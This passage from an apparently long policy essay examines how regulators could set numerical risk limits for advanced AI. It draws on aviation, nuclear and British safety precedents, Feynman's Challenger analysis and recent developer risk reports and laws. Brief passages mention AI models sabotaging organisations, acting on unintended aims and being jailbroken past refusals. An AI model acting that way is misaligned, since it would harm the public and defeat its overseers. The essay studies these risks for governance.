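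Expected harm suits a budget because it can usually be added across models, unlike an exceedance probability. The regulator must also decide when a model stops using its share of the budget. A developer can switch off a model running on its own computers, but a model that people have downloaded may go on causing harm for years.

### Rules for probabilities that nobody trusts

In the running example, the analysts may be fairly sure of the median but much less sure of the rare, large losses. Suppose they think the 95th percentile could be anywhere from $1 billion to $20 billion. The expected harm then ranges from about $270 million to about $18 billion.

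A cautious regulator would act if any plausible estimate exceeded the limit, and a permissive one only if all of them did. With a $1 billion limit on expected harm, only the cautious regulator would stop this model. The cautious rule seems better suited to irreversible harms, but under it a developer that admits to a wide range of estimates gets stricter treatment than one that hides its uncertainty.

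Other rules ignore probabilities altogether. This invented table shows the net benefit to society of three choices, in billions of dollars.

| Choice | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +2 | −20 |
| Release to vetted customers | +1 | −1 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad, which here is withholding the model. The minimax regret rule compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. That option is releasing the model only to vetted customers, which is never more than $1 billion worse than the best choice, while withholding a safe model wastes $2 billion.

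If the regulator is willing to use probabilities, the restricted release is best whenever the chance of danger is between 5 and 50 per cent. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and still lead to the right choice.

The worst-case rule is seriously flawed because its answer depends on which outcomes people put in the table. Withholding scores zero here only because the table leaves out possibilities such as a less careful rival taking the customers. The rule also gives a one-in-a-billion disaster the same weight as a likely one.

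Other industries often use fixed tests instead of probabilities for the worst accidents. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine such tests with probabilities. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), also requires designs in which no single failure prevents a safe landing. Banks must show that they could survive a severe recession.

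The strictest case is SUBSAFE, the United States Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight. Its inspectors accept only evidence they can verify, such as measurements and test results. They do not use probabilistic risk assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them.

Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it is. They accept that nobody can prove this for today's models, whose possible behaviours are too varied to list and too poorly understood to rule out. Even a mathematical proof would hold only if its assumptions did, so requiring zero probability would in practice be a ban. Developers could meet more modest tests now. For example, a regulator could require that no single safeguard failure lets a user get working attack code, and hire people to try to break each safeguard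 in turn.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators chose their limits

Aviation limits each possible catastrophic fault in an airliner to one occurrence per billion flight-hours, a figure that came partly from the accident record. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and about a tenth of these were due to faults in the aircraft's systems. Engineers wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million for all such faults combined. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided the limit equally among them. The assumption of 100 was arbitrary, but it gave designers a target.

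The permitted frequency also depends on severity. The helicopter magazine *Vertical* reports that European rules for aircraft that take off vertically allow minor failures once in 1,000 flight-hours, a million times as often as catastrophic ones.

The NRC reached its limit for American reactors in stages. Its 1986 policy statement set public health goals that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the background risk of death from accidents or cancer. It also aimed for reasonable assurance that a severe core damage accident would not happen, but according to NRC (1997), it gave no number for this. Commissioner Frederick Bernthal suggested adding a figure and implied one such accident in 10,000 reactor-years. In May 1987, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the same figure as a subsidiary objective.

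The limit on core damage therefore stands in for a goal about deaths. Recent studies of severe accidents suggest that the limit is cautious, since EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, finds large margins between the health goals and the limits used in their place. According to an NRC policy paper, the safety goals are for general use, not for decisions on particular licences. In 1996, the advisory committee recommended using them to derive guidelines for individual plants.

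Countries set different limits for the same nuclear accidents. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety limits, lists a limit for core damage of once per 10,000 reactor-years in the United States and Japan, but once per 100,000 in France, Russia, Finland and Canada. For a large release of radioactive material, the limits range from once per 100,000 reactor-years in the United States to once per ten million in France and Russia.

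A limit per reactor also does not cap the total risk across all reactors. If 400 reactors all ran exactly at the American limit, there would be a core damage accident about every 25 years on average.

### How Britain chose its limits

HSE sets the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It considers a yearly risk of 1 in a million broadly acceptable, because people already live with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime.

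HSE based its limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths on a political decision about industrial plants on Canvey Island, on the Thames, which posed a risk to people living nearby. After Parliament had discussed reports on the risk and the plants had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The limit therefore reflects what a government accepted in one case, though the government later applied it to other sites.

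HSE calls its limits "merely guidelines" and says they rarely make a difference. In 1999–2000, the yearly risk of death for British workers in farming, forestry and similar jobs was about one in 13,000, far below the limit. Public concern often matters more. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who endangered tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

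HSE also warns that its limit for multiple deaths applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit other kinds of risk, such as a burst dam or a stadium crush. An earlier document on nuclear power stations, published by ONR, the British nuclear regulator, also explains that the risks of some industries are more tolerable than those of others.

### Limits proposed for AI

Few people have proposed numerical risk limits for AI. Campos and colleagues at SaferAI would eventually express the limit as probability multiplied by severity. Until analysts can estimate severity well, the group would set a maximum probability for a described scenario. Their example is a limit of 10 per cent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

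This example is meant to illustrate the format. As a real limit it would be very loose, because a model that only just met it every year would have a 65 per cent chance of enabling such an attack within ten years. It also doesn't specify whether a brief local power cut would count.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) decline to draw numerical red lines. They recommend limits that include a safety margin and are "good, not perfect". If analysts thought the true harm might be three times their estimate, a regulator that wanted to keep expected harm below $1 billion could set the limit at about $330 million.

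*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that limits on AI risk should be much stricter than those for buildings, because a building collapse doesn't cause human extinction. But its author doesn't want regulators to ask AI companies for low probabilities, because the companies would produce clever arguments for them. This is a problem for very strict limits, since the stricter a limit is, the harder it is to check whether a developer meets it.

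Members of the public also seem to want strict limits. In a survey of 933 Australians reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lives by 20 years, and 80 per cent would accept a ten-year delay to cut the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Answers to hypothetical questions may not predict what people would accept once the benefits were available. The figure of 4,000 in the title relies on forecasts of AI catastrophe, which are far less certain than aviation statistics.

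Copying another industry's limit is common. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. But the limits they found for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so a developer could find precedents for very different limits.

The limits set by these precedents may also be impossible to meet. Extending HSE's line to a million deaths would give a limit of one in 100 million a year. In the forecasting tournament of late 2022, the superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, or about one in 20,000 a year. That is about 5,000 times the limit for a million deaths, and extinction would be far worse. A government that adopted the line would have to reject these forecasts or stop the most advanced AI development.

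Most of these researchers think that governments should choose the limits. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the limit through a democratic process. Until then, they want companies to publish their own limits, consult the public and justify any large departure from other industries' norms. Raman and colleagues would involve many groups in the decision. The Canvey Island case suggests that a government might make more progress by asking whether a particular, well-described risk is acceptable than by asking for a number in the abstract.

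### Estimates that hover near a limit

A single limit can make decisions unstable. Suppose a model's true expected harm is $900 million, the limit is $1 billion, and each new estimate is within a factor of two of the truth about two thirds of the time. Then 44 per cent of estimates would exceed the limit. If the developer made a fresh estimate every three months, the model's status would change at about half of the reviews, even though the model stayed the same.

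A regulator can reduce this problem by using separate levels for imposing and lifting safeguards. For example, strict safeguards could begin when an estimate exceeds $1 billion and end only when one falls below $250 million. The model's status would then change at about one review in 17. But the model would be under strict safeguards about 93 per cent of the time, even though its true risk is below the limit. That may be justified where a mistake would be irreversible, but excessive for ordinary fraud.

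Graded responses make each change less dramatic. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to tell its board or the regulator, or to run a further set of tests, instead of stopping a release outright. With several thresholds, each could trigger a stronger response. For the running example, a regulator might use these steps:

| Expected yearly harm | Response |
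|---|---|
| Below $100 million | Publish the estimate |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Add every safeguard whose cost is reasonable |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | Release to vetted customers only, after outside tests |
| Above $10 billion | No release |

At an estimated harm of $1.7 billion, the model would go to vetted customers. If a new estimate lowered that to $900 million, the model could have a wider release with more safeguards, which is a smaller change than going from a ban to no restrictions. These steps are still tiers, but each model is placed in one according to a published estimate of harm.

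HSE similarly advises against building most homes near chemical plants where a resident's yearly risk of death would be above ten in a million. It raises no safety objection below one in a million and looks more closely at cases in between. It is stricter about new homes than existing ones because refusing permission costs much less than making an existing site safer. The same reasoning supports stricter limits before an AI release than after it, particularly for downloadable models, because developers cannot recall them.

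### When more evidence is worth buying

Evidence has value only if it could change a decision. Suppose analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that a model's expected harm is $100 million and a 20 per cent chance that it is $5 billion. The overall expected harm is $1.08 billion. A safeguard that would prevent nearly all of that harm costs $600 million, so without further evidence the developer should install it.

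If a study could reveal which case holds, the developer would install the safeguard only in the dangerous one. The expected cost would be 0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $600 million, or $200 million, so the study would be worth up to $400 million.

Real studies make mistakes. If the study detected a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm over a safe one 10 per cent of the time, the expected cost would be about $416 million and the study would be worth about $184 million. Nearly half of the expected cost would come from the 4 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and the study misses it.

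If the safeguard cost only $50 million, the study would be worth nothing, because the developer should install it whether the harm is $100 million or $5 billion.

For AI, delay probably costs more than the research. SaferAI's elicitation with nine experts cost about $10,000 but took eight weeks, and developers release new models every few months. A developer can avoid much of the cost of delay by offering the model to vetted customers during the study, as long as the harm from that limited release would be small. If the model is already available to everyone, the public carries the risk until the study ends.

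The choice of rule also affects a developer's incentive to gather evidence. Under a cap on expected harm, a developer that already passes has little to gain from a study and might fail because of it. In the example above, a developer with an estimate of $1.08 billion and a limit of $1.2 billion could release the model without doing the study. If the study showed that the model was dangerous, the developer would have to install the safeguard or cancel the release. A regulator that wants the evidence would have to require the study or set a stricter limit for estimates with a wide range.

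## Who makes the estimate, who checks it and what the law asks for

Today the estimate used in a decision rule usually comes from the developer, which earns money if the model passes. The developer can get a low figure without falsifying anything, because several reasonable methods give different results and it can choose among them.

### Moving a number without breaking a rule

In an invented example, a regulator allows a model at most a 0.1 per cent chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage, but lets the developer choose how to estimate that chance. The developer asks three experts to estimate it for the next year, and they answer 0.2, 1 and 6 per cent. Each choice builds on the earlier ones.

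| Choice | Reason the developer could give | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average all three answers | This is the simplest method | 2.4% |
| Leave out the highest answer | That expert has never worked with AI models | 0.6% |
| Use the geometric average | The experts differ by multiples | 0.45% |
| Drop a scenario that accounts for a third of the risk | It has no precedent | 0.30% |
| Count rivals' models in the baseline | They already give attackers half of the help | 0.15% |
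| Cover six months instead of a year | A new model will have replaced this one by then | 0.07% |

The last figure is about a thirtieth of the first, and it meets the limit. Any of the reasons might be sincere, and some might be right, but an official who received only the last figure could not tell whether they were.

A regulator can fix the period, the baseline and the averaging method in advance. The experts and scenarios are harder to fix, because few people are qualified to answer and the list of scenarios has to change as new kinds of attack appear. The regulator could pick the experts itself, or require the developer to publish every answer along with the estimates that other choices would have produced. A reader who saw 2.4 per cent next to 0.07 per cent would know that the result depended on the developer's choices.

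A developer could also publish a figure that is too low because of the method used to estimate it. In the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, participants suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. A lower bound of 0.07 per cent is compatible with a true risk of 5 per cent, so a developer cannot use it to show that a model meets a limit of 0.1 per cent.

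### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry, compared NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight. Working engineers put it at roughly one in 100 and managers at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman wrote, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

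The estimates for the shuttle's main engines differed just as widely:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman used the test record to estimate the risk roughly. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance is one in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that remained unfixed.

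The range safety officer had estimated the reliability of the solid-fuel boosters from nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 failed. Allowing for early design errors, Feynman considered a failure rate of one in 50 fairer for mature rockets, and perhaps slightly below one in 100 with special care. NASA officials discounted this record because the rockets had carried no crew, and argued that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

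*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22 per cent at the engineers' rate and 0.025 per cent at the managers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to protect their funding, or they may have believed the figure, which would mean that they had hardly communicated with their own engineers. An auditor of AI developers who looked only for dishonesty would miss the second problem.

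### Thresholds in words can move too

Rules that contain no probabilities can weaken in the same way, as Feynman also found at NASA. NASA's original rule for certifying an engine seems to have required two sample engines to each run for twice the certified time without failure. Because NASA kept replacing parts, it then applied the rule to separate components. It had found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. American aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit for the blades. Finally, officials counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman thought officials altered the criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that flights could leave on time.

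Critics see signs of something similar in AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) found that Anthropic had reworded its thresholds in August 2026. For novel biological weapons, the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. thezvi accepts this as a main scenario but worries that the wording leaves out other routes. He expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. But he also expects developers to act on a plainly dangerous model that stays below the threshold on a technicality.

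Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated risk tolerance makes this kind of weakening visible. A company without one still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders cannot see that level. If a company raised its stated limit from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, outsiders could see that it now accepted five times as much risk.

The argument is only partly right, because a company can keep the limit and lower the estimate instead. The NASA managers' estimate of one in 100,000 was explicit and precise, but they gave no calculation that anyone could check. Feynman could refute it because he had flight records, engine tests and interviews with engineers. Explicit assumptions therefore help only where the developer publishes them and someone independent has enough evidence to test them. Under those conditions, a number is easier to challenge than a phrase such as "meaningful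 uplift".

### What developers publish

Developers still report their overall conclusions in words. OpenAI called Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is far more detailed. It covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and the safeguards around them. For each threat, Anthropic considers both the risk that its models add to what other developers' systems already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It then gives these ratings:

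| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up a field dangerously | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic comes closest to giving a number when it describes the severity of sabotage it is concerned with, which is sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50 per cent. But it gives no starting likelihood. A 50 per cent increase would add 0.05 percentage points to a risk of 0.1 per cent and five points to a risk of 10 per cent.

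The August report moved closer to a risk model, at least for misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that Anthropic treated the other threats less formally. As thezvi quotes it, the report defines the risk as expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic splits this into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is widespread in the model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, the calculation is:

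Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

This is an expected-harm equation, but Anthropic fills it in with words rather than numbers. It considers severe, widespread misalignment "very unlikely" and the resulting harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One careful reader might take that as a 1 per cent probability with 40 per cent of the harm getting through, and another as a 0.01 per cent probability with 30 per cent getting through. Their estimates of expected harm would differ by a factor of more than 100.

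Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a "very low" risk, but rated the risk "low" because the company had become less certain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. This caution is sensible, but the single word "low" combines the size of the risk with doubt about it. A probability distribution would show whether Anthropic had raised its central estimate or widened the range around it.

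The labels "low" and "very low" are also easy to mix up. Anthropic (2026) originally described alignment risk as "low" in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, but as "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary on 25 June.

Anthropic's August report revised the February rating for known biological weapons because of a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. A numerical estimate in February would also have been wrong, since it would have been calculated as if the filters were on. But if the estimate had included the share of traffic that the filters covered, Anthropic could have corrected that input and published the size of the error.

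Cyberattacks have no rating because Anthropic's policy does not require it to assess them in these reports. Yet according to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), cyberattacks are the biggest reason for the changes in the document. The choice of scenarios can therefore matter as much for verbal ratings as for numerical ones.

### Outside reviews of the ratings

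Anthropic has let outsiders check some of this work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

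A few weeks without incident are very weak evidence about a rare catastrophe. It is also unclear how much METR and Anthropic agree, since both could use the same phrase even if METR meant one in 1,000 and Anthropic one in a million.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support Anthropic's February rating of "very low" risk from automated research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, so METR's judgement was better informed than most outsiders' could be.

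These reviews depend largely on the company's cooperation. The third version of Anthropic's scaling policy includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. But thezvi reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report and did not. Internal checks are scarce elsewhere, and seven of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI rated scored zero for the role of internal audit.

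### What the laws require

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to publish the probability of a catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must model these risks, which means describing how harm could come about, and estimate them. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them, and experts have not agreed on what they are.

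The Code permits continuous risk estimates but does not require them. Under its measure on estimation, signatories may report a risk as a probability distribution, a matrix or a verbal score such as "moderate". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and they may add risk estimates to these tiers.

California's SB 53 requires developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and safeguards. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It sets no numerical probability, so a one in 20 chance and a one in 10,000 chance could both count as plausible. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its risk reports and covers SB 53's definition in separate compliance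 documents, so a rating of "very low" in the risk reports does not necessarily refer to the harms that California lists.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks covering severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents. The incident reports could eventually help analysts test their estimates, but a company can meet the framework requirement without calculating a risk.

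SB 53 may discourage numbers, because developers can be fined for breaking promises they write themselves. A company that promises to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below 0.1 per cent takes on a legal risk that a company promising to keep it "low" largely avoids. If a government wants numbers, it will probably have to require them from every developer.

### Separating the builder from the checker

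Feynman highly praised the way NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. NASA checked the software in stages, then a separate group tested it as a sceptical customer would. When that group found an error, which had happened only about six times, the programmers treated it as very serious and studied how it had arisen. Feynman saw no sign there of the gradual lowering of standards he had found in the boosters and engines, although managers had suggested cutting the tests to save money.

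Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a similar division for AI. Developers would build at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators would check, challenge or extend them using their own information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it. One proposal is to assign evaluators at random from a pool, so that a developer cannot pick a lenient one. This would probably do more to prevent biased choices than more rules about averaging, because the evaluator would have no stake in the release.

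Evaluators need data that a developer may not want to publish. A detailed risk model for a biological attack could show terrorists which step is hardest and how to get past it. Participants therefore proposed tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings while trusted technical bodies see detailed scenarios and figures. Anthropic already does something like this. Its February report has a redacted appendix, and the company gave internal critics and some outside reviewers the text it withheld from its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview.

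The participants thought that the structure of a risk model would often be more useful to share than its figures, but under tiered disclosure, members of the public who see only the structure cannot recalculate the result. For cybercrime, developers could probably publish nearly everything, since police and security companies already describe common attacks in detail. For pathogens, the public would have to trust the evaluators, so the evaluators' independence matters more.

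Fear of lawsuits may also deter developers from disclosing risks. A company that publishes a dangerous scenario before it has a safeguard in place could create evidence against itself. Participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect people who disclose risks in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects safety reports because companies were reluctant to give them directly to regulators. Safe-harbour rules should protect the disclosure but not the underlying conduct, or a company could escape responsibility for a known danger by reporting it.

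Some participants wanted an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models. If different groups built several AI risk models, one developer's assumptions would be less likely to decide the result, and large differences between the models would show which assumptions mattered. But Jackson and colleagues warn that governments have put pressure on the climate panel and that it has tended to understate the pace of warming. Governments and companies with a stake in AI could push a similar body to make its estimates too low.

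### Keeping the estimates up to date

SaferAI's elicitation took eight weeks for one scenario. Anthropic wrote about the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. A panel that started an eight-week elicitation when one model appeared would finish at about the time the next one did. Covering all nine of SaferAI's scenarios one after another would take the same panel well over a year.

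Developers do not have to consult the experts again for every model, because the experts' answers already cover several levels of ability. Analysts can test a new model and look up the matching estimate the same day. This works until models become too capable for the benchmark to measure, or attackers and defenders change their methods.

Most workshop participants wanted estimates to be updated when important new evidence appeared, not only on a fixed schedule. Possible triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a surprising test result or the failure of a major assumption. Analysts would keep a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each, so they could tell which estimates a new event affected. They would also need incident reports and records of how people use the models, much of which only developers have. Participants doubted that the small, poorly funded groups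 now doing this work could keep up.

Anthropic reports every three to six months, and its August report shows why a fixed schedule is not enough. The report came out on the 14th but covered events only up to 15 July. It also discussed Model 2, an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic did not plan to release. A regulator that asked for estimates only before a public release would never have received one for Model 2, even though Anthropic's staff could use it for research.

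## Arrangements that keep both tiers and estimates

A regulator can combine tiers and estimates in several ways. It can use an estimate of harm to place a model in a tier, or use a risk model to set the pass mark for a capability test, and the result then determines what happens. A developer can keep an ordinary capability tier and publish an estimate beside it. The same model can be treated differently under each arrangement, and differently again under a rule that uses the estimate alone.

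### One model under four arrangements

Suppose a regulator accepts up to $1 billion of expected harm a year from any one model. A developer tests its new model on 100 hacking tasks and must apply strict safeguards if the model solves at least 50. It solves 47. Analysts put the expected yearly harm at $600 million, and they are 90 per cent sure that the true figure lies between $150 million and $2.4 billion. If their uncertainty is lognormal, the $600 million is the median, the mean is about $860 million, and there is a 27 per cent chance that the true figure is above the limit.

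| Arrangement | What triggers strict safeguards | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Tier cut from expected harm | The estimate plus a safety margin exceeds $1 billion | Strict safeguards |
| Capability threshold set with a risk model | The model solves 50 tasks | None yet, though the estimate may prompt more tests |
| Capability tier with a published estimate | The model solves 50 tasks | None, but readers see the 27 per cent |
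| Estimate alone | The mean exceeds $1 billion | None |

Small changes would alter these results. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would solve 47 or fewer tasks about 31 per cent of the time, so the test cannot reliably distinguish the assessed model from one at the threshold. If the analysts raised their median from $600 million to $750 million, the mean would be about $1.07 billion, and the model would fail under the estimate alone. It would also fail if the regulator required 95 per cent confidence that the harm was below the limit.

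Relying on the estimate alone also means that if the analysts overlook a whole route to harm, no other rule restricts the model's release. A capability tier would still require safeguards for a highly capable model.

### Tiers cut from expected harm

Caputo and colleagues, who would define tiers by expected harm, accept that the error bars on harm estimates will sometimes be too wide for this. For those risks, they propose that assessors choose representative scenarios. The top tier would stand for the full scenario and lower tiers for partial versions of it. In an attack on a city's water supply, for example, the top tier might cover models that help attackers cut off the water, and a lower tier those that only help them get into the control system. Where assessors can't construct scenarios either, they would use capability tiers.

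They would also add a safety buffer to each boundary, so that a borderline model does not end up in too low a tier. The buffer grows with the measurement error and the severity of the tier. In the example, a buffer that covers the analysts' upper figure of $2.4 billion puts the model in the stricter tier. The developer would have to cut the harm by about 58 per cent to bring that figure to $1 billion.

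The memo does not specify how wide the error bars must be before assessors abandon the estimate for a fallback. The analysts' upper figure is 16 times their lower one. If assessors decided that this range was too wide and used the capability test instead, the model's 47 tasks would put it in the lower tier, so greater uncertainty would have led to lighter safeguards. A buffer of five tasks on the test would prevent this, and the memo's rule on buffers seems general enough to require one.

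Caputo and colleagues propose placing a model in a tier several times. Before training, the developer would forecast the model's abilities from the planned computing power, data and design, and use the forecast to decide how strongly to protect it against theft. The developer would then correct the forecast with tests during and after training. After release, a new way of getting past the model's refusals could move it up a tier even if the developer had not changed it.

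The memo describes two ways to decide which safeguards a model needs. The developer could choose any mix that lowers the risk estimate far enough, which gives it a reason to find cheaper safeguards. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while little is known about how well safeguards work, or if the regulator does not trust companies to weigh cost against risk. If attackers can remove the safeguards, a very capable model might stay in the unacceptable tier whatever the developer adds.

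### Capability thresholds set with a risk model

Koessler and colleagues want companies to base decisions on capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds to help set those thresholds. But they see advantages in basing decisions directly on risk estimates, including consistency. A company can apply the same limit, in deaths or dollars, to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may accidentally tolerate far more risk in one area than in the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could compare risks across the two areas using estimates alone, without setting a limit.

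A risk limit also ties the estimate to an action, so a company can't commission an estimate and then ignore it. Because it doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it doesn't lock in today's methods. Capability thresholds can also be too strict when companies consider only whether an ability could cause a disaster, not how likely that is.

Their main objection is that the estimates are unreliable, partly because the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Regulators would also need a lot of expertise to check the estimates, and might have to produce their own.

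Another objection is that a general-purpose technology has countless effects that developers can't foresee or be held responsible for. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already deals with this problem, because causing a harm is not always enough to make someone liable for it. Regulators would have to specify which effects count.

To make it harder to produce a low estimate on purpose, they suggest having separate assessors estimate how much AI helps with each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the pathogen. An assessor who saw only one step would find it harder to steer the total towards a limit. But the company could still choose the assessors and how to combine their answers.

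Koessler and colleagues also acknowledge that setting a limit requires hard moral choices, such as how much weight to give future generations. They point out that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model, and see this as a reason to start the public discussion early.

They prefer capability thresholds for now because capability test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. When setting a capability threshold, they would treat the risk estimate as one consideration alongside expert judgement and engineering principles such as having backup safeguards. A company could keep a threshold that the estimate suggests is too loose if the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate.

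That last exception could undo the arrangement. There are always good reasons to distrust an estimate of AI risk, so a company could cite them only when the estimate was inconvenient. A regulator could limit this by requiring a written reason and asking whether the company had relied on equally uncertain estimates elsewhere.

Koessler and colleagues would also let risk estimates inform release decisions directly, as a backup for capability thresholds that are badly placed or out of date. Suppose that a year ago the developer set its threshold at 50 tasks, when a model at that level would have caused $1 billion of harm. If the number of criminals using AI has since doubled, a model that solves 50 tasks might now cause $2 billion. The test result would be the same, but a new risk estimate would show the increase.

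### A capability tier with a published estimate

A developer could keep its tiers unchanged and publish a risk estimate with each release. The estimate would not trigger any action by itself. In the example, the developer could release the model without strict safeguards, but the public would know that the analysts had estimated a 27 per cent chance of harm above the limit.

Outsiders could also use the figure to question the decision. A safeguard that cost $200 million and halved the harm would prevent about $430 million of expected damage a year, so it would be worth installing even though neither the test nor the mean estimate requires it.

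The developer would have less reason to push the estimate down, since the release would not depend on it. It would still have some reason, because customers, journalists and courts could read the figure. Before any decision depended on the estimates, analysts could compare several years of estimates for ordinary cybercrime with actual losses, although this would not test the estimates for rare disasters.

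The drawback is that the developer could publish an alarming estimate and carry on. A regulator could strengthen the arrangement by requiring extra safeguards when the estimate is high, without ever waiving those the tier requires when it is low. A developer would then gain less from a falsely low estimate, because a model in a high tier would need its safeguards anyway.

### How American nuclear regulators combine rules and estimates

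Nuclear regulators in the United States have combined fixed rules with risk estimates for decades. The fixed rules require a plant to survive each accident on a list of possible accidents, with a safety margin. Touzet and colleagues describe a typical case, in which the reactor suddenly loses its cooling water and the most important piece of safety equipment fails at the same time. The operator must prove that the emergency cooling would still protect the core. The plant passes or fails without anyone calculating how likely the accident is.

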